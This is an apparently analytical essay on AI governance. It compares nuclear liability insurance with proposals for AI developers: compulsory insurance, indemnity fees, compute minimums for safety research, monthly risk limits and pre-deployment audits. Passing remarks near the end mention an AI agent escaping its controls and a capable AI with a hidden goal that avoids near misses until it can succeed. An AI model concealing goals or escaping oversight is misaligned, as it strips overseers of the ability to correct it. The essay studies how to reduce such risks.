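In the 1950s, American companies were unwilling to build nuclear plants if a single accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped their liability and committed the government to paying damages above what private insurers would cover. The government charged a fee for this, based on each plant's maximum power output. As Trout points out, an operator could lower its fee only by choosing a less powerful reactor, so the fee did not reward careful operation.

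In 1975, Congress added a layer of coverage that reactor operators provide for each other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, through "retrospective premiums" of up to about $158 million per reactor. With a possible 5 percent surcharge on these premiums, the two layers provide about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for damage beyond that amount.

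Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. The site's own insurance pays $0.5 billion, and the owners of all 95 reactors split the remaining $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The owner of the damaged reactor therefore pays only about 1 percent of the public's losses, which by itself is a weak reason to be careful, although it also loses a very expensive plant. But the owners of the other 94 reactors pay $9.4 billion for an accident they didn't cause, which gives them a strong reason to care how other owners run their plants.

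The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 made that shared interest obvious. The claims were small. *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), puts the pool's payments for claims and litigation at about $71 million. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families returned the unspent money as asked. The NRC was more worried that an operator might be unable to pay for cleaning up its own site. It now requires $1.06 billion of insurance for this at each site. The only provider is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the operators.

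After the accident the industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practices among them. NEIL requires its members to join INPO (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*). When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the unusual step of passing them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

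No American accident since 1957 has exhausted the first layer of insurance. This record doesn't show how much the arrangement has helped, however, because serious nuclear accidents are rare and the government was regulating the plants throughout. Critics call the cap a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, whereas the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

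The shared layer is also only a promise to pay later. The law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, so the full amount would take more than six years to arrive. If the public turned against nuclear power and the government closed the other plants, as Japan did after Fukushima, their owners might struggle to pay at all.

### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

Trout proposes a similar system for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Only the developer would be liable, whether or not it was at fault, and it would have to carry insurance. The law would cap its liability, because insurers would otherwise charge too much or refuse to sell cover.

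A company can never pay more than it owns. If the law caps liability well above a developer's assets and requires insurance up to the cap, the developer is financially responsible for more harm than it would be otherwise, even though a cap seems to invite moral hazard. Trout doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them reduce their activity.

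In the first section's example of a judgment-proof developer, a failure does harm worth 80, but the developer has only 40, so it chooses an effort of 0.40. Suppose it has to insure the full 80, and its insurer can observe its effort, e, and charge a premium of 80(1 − e). Each increase in effort now saves the developer twice as much as before, so it chooses 0.80, the best level for everybody, and pays a premium of 16, which it can afford.

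But if the premium reflects only half of any change in effort, the developer's effort returns to 0.40. With a fixed premium, it makes no effort. Insurance therefore improves safety only if the insurer can tell careful developers from careless ones, or can make them follow its rules.

Trout expects insurers to do this better for AI catastrophes than for many ordinary risks. They would have almost no past claims to learn from, so they would have to inspect developers and study how accidents might happen. They would probably have to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do, and a single pool can fund safety research without a competitor benefiting from it. An overconfident developer that might have dismissed a remote loss would also have to pay a definite premium now.

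Trout (2025) narrows the proposal to a mandate for catastrophic risks only. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover a few major developers, and the mandate would bar them from insuring themselves through a company they own outright. Trout has a professional interest in the idea, but also reports that insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers, or encourage customers to comply superficially and hide information.

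*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also notes that insurers and developers may disagree about what counts as an AI incident. A radioactive release is easier to recognise than harm from a model that many companies have adapted.

AI developers may find the inspections harder to copy than the insurance. American electric utilities mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers, but AI developers compete directly and guard their methods. An AI mutual would probably need independent inspectors who could report a danger to the other members without revealing how the model worked.

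### Charging for the rescue in advance

Trout proposes that the government cover developers for losses too large for any insurer, and charge them for the coverage. Every developer above a certain level of computing power would have to join and pay a risk-based fee for each training run.

To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers. It would pay them using the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose respondents expect 10 percent of their peers to put the chance of a disaster above 5 percent, but 30 percent do. Those who gave that answer would earn a reward. If most other respondents answer honestly, each respondent can expect to earn most by being honest too. A developer still has a reason to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's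 fee.

Part of the revenue would pay for safety research that developers choose to support. Under the matching formula that Trout recommends, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, $12 million of it from the government. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula therefore directs more government money to work that several developers find useful and that each might otherwise leave to the others.

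The scheme's greatest weakness is that it makes a possible rescue certain. In the model, r rises to 1 and the developer no longer risks losing 40. If it pays a fee of 40(1 − e), it still chooses an effort of 0.40. But if the fee reflects only a quarter of any change in effort, it chooses 0.10, half the effort it would choose with an uncertain rescue and no scheme.

This is a real concern because Trout's sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended on that estimate alone, a developer could lower it only by training a smaller model. The scheme would then repeat the mistake of the early nuclear fees. Trout does mention individual fees, which would have to reflect each developer's safeguards. Trout acknowledges that the survey method and the matching formula need more testing.

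### Minimum compute for safety research

A government can instead require some of the safety work. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested requiring developers to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for improving capabilities.

The obvious way to cheat is to label capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project therefore wants developers to publish the code and results of the required safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would then be funding research that also benefits its rivals. But publication could also discourage researchers from experimenting on the company's best models, because they would have to reveal how those models are designed. The group suggests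 starting with a requirement of about 5 percent and raising it if it produces useful safety work.

Gan estimates how much extra computing power for safety might reduce the chance of catastrophe. In a model where this computing power comes from customers and the lab spends more of it early on, a 75 percent chance falls to 51 percent, and a 25 percent chance falls to 14 percent. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. The size of the benefit depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured.

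Computing power is easier to measure than alignment, though still difficult. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which companies log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor checks them. Each company also describes a random sample of the projects that it says do not improve capabilities. In the paper's example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capability research and 4 percent on other research.

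Dean and Larsen think determined cheating would defeat the basic system, but that additional checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company that claims to use 5 percent for capabilities could be using 11 percent. This error hardly matters for the safety minimum, but it could more than double the capabilities research that the rule is meant to restrict. Companies might also use chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that this is why almost any rule to slow AI research needs an audited account of computing power.

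Unlike a deposit, a compute minimum has an effect that does not depend on what the developer expects. A developer convinced that future AI will solve alignment still has to do some of the research now. This is especially useful if the later rescue needs earlier work to build on, as the automated researchers in Anthropic's experiments did. But the rule can only make a company use its chips, so a company that doesn't care about the results could assign its weakest researchers to the work.

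### Limits on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term design was a direct limit on risk. Several outside groups with access similar to an employee's would estimate the risk each company was about to take, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. The example limit is a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

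A developer could meet such a limit by whatever means worked best, such as closer monitoring or a safer but less efficient design. The developer would get no credit for tools that did not exist yet, unless the assessors shared its optimism about them.

Monthly risks add up, though. If three companies each ran an independent 1 percent risk of catastrophe a month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 percent. If progress took twice as long at the same monthly risk, the chance would be 66 percent. So a limit that slows development also has to lower the monthly risk, or the extra months could make a catastrophe more likely.

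The rule requires a numerical estimate of risk, but no established method produces one. The AI Futures Project notes that an existing outside assessment by the evaluation group METR does not include such an estimate. Companies would also press assessors for lower figures, and a hostile government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project worries that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to cheat. By December, Lifland was saying that the project preferred caps on computing power for now.

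The monthly limit also gives companies little incentive to do research with distant benefits. A company could keep this month's risk low by using weak models and careful monitoring and still leave the problem of aligning superintelligence to its future systems.

### Audits before a capability step

An audit can make a developer show that it has done the necessary work before moving on to a more dangerous system. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Lifland expects disputes about which models to block, because the science of assessing risk is still immature.

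Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a system modeled on the rules that make banks hold more capital when they take more risk. Developers would face stricter controls and more audits as their models became more capable or less reliable, and whenever capabilities were rising quickly across the industry. The system would first apply to models that companies use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell.

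One of Mehta's measures counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave, and gives more weight to testers with better access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1, and an hour with only the ordinary public interface counts as 0.2. For equally independent testers, 1,000 hours through the interface are worth 200 with full access. Mehta calls these weights placeholders, but they at least discourage a company from claiming that long but superficial testing is thorough.

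Another measure multiplies a model's computing power by its autonomy and by its reach, meaning how many systems and people it could affect. If a company connects an isolated model to an internal network and the model's reach rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the measured danger increases fivefold even though the model hasn't changed. An audit before training would miss this increase, so auditors have to return whenever the company uses a model in a new way.

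Developers may also come to treat the auditor as another rescuer. Suppose an auditor catches half of all faults before they do harm, and the developer loses nothing by correcting them. Effort then falls from 0.40 to 0.20, as it did with a rescue that came half the time. If a failed audit causes a loss of 20 through delay, effort rises to 0.30. That loss has to reach 40, the same as the loss from the accident, to restore effort fully.

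A government may find it hard to impose such a delay. By the time of the audit, the developer will have spent billions on the model, and a foreign rival may be close behind. Time inconsistency is therefore a problem here too, even though no disaster has happened yet. Auditing before the main training run would help, because the developer would lose less money by stopping, but the auditors would know less about the model.

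### When nobody could pay afterwards

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to claim a deposit or pay out on an insurance policy. An insurer therefore has no reason to charge for the risk of extinction, and would care about it only to the extent that the same faults might also cause a smaller disaster. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks too.

Deposits and liability can still have some effect if they apply to near misses. Trout's definition of a critical AI occurrence includes events that could easily have become catastrophes, so a developer might have to pay if its agent escaped its controls but did little damage. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when an ordinary harm suggests that a developer was also risking an uninsurable one. Trout replies that such warning signs may be hard to find, that courts would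 be inconsistent in estimating their connection to the uninsurable risk, and that companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. A capable AI with a hidden goal might also avoid near misses until it could succeed.

A fee can still work because the developer pays it before the training run. But it would be a tax on risk, since nobody could receive compensation afterward. Suppose the government values each of 8 billion lives at only $1 million. The fee for a training run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone would then be $800 billion, which amounts to a ban. At 1 in a million, it would be $8 billion, which a leading developer might pay. Experts can easily disagree by a factor of 100, so whether the training happens could depend on the survey's result.

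Compute minimums, risk limits and audits also act before the event. The AI Futures Project built its risk assessments around forecasts because checks after the event are useless when a single failure is irreversible. Its example limit is still very lenient. The fee above would price a 1 percent chance of extinction at $80 trillion. The group compares its limit with American aviation rules, which allow a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It accepts the higher risk because it thinks a race without limits would be far more dangerous.

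### Matching the design to the expected rescuer

A design can fail because it targets the wrong rescuer, even if it works exactly as planned.

| Design | Does rescue depend on earlier effort? | Does the developer pay in advance? | Will it hold in a disaster? | Can anyone measure what it requires? | Expected rescue it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of no rescue | No | No | Doubtful | Yes | Government bailout |
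| Deposit | No, but failure still costs the developer | Yes | If the government can't return it | If the law defines failure clearly | Bailout, or the developer's own later repairs |
| Compulsory insurance | If premiums follow risk | Partly | Up to the limit of cover | Poorly so far | Government payment of damages |
| Indemnity with a fee | If the fee follows effort | Yes | Yes, short of extinction | Only through expert opinion | Government payment of damages |
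| Compute minimum | No, but it requires some effort now | Yes | The work is already done | Fairly well | Automated alignment research |
| Monthly risk limit | No, but it limits present danger | Yes, through precautions and delay | It acts beforehand | Poorly so far | Later patches and defensive AI |
| Audit before a capability step | No, but the step does | Yes, through testing and delay | It acts beforehand, if the government enforces it | Partly | Future regulation and later patches |

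An insurance mandate would do little about a developer that neglects alignment because it expects better tools next year. Its insurer might share that expectation and lower the premium. A compute minimum suits this case better, although Gan's result on timing suggests letting developers postpone some of the work if research becomes more productive and early knowledge goes out of date. However, a compute minimum would not stop lenders from relying on a government guarantee.

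If developers are waiting for a regulator, the government could announce that the first compulsory audit will examine work done before the law takes effect. Developers would then have less reason to wait for the final rules, as long as the government said early which kinds of work would count.

A deposit could also secure a promise of later effort, as it does with oil wells. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team was too vague for outsiders to enforce. A developer making a similar promise could specify how much computing power it would provide each year and deposit money with a third party. The third party would return a quarter of the deposit after each audit that confirmed delivery. The developer could still break the promise, but it would lose the money while it was able to do the research, well before anyone knew whether the rescue would arrive.
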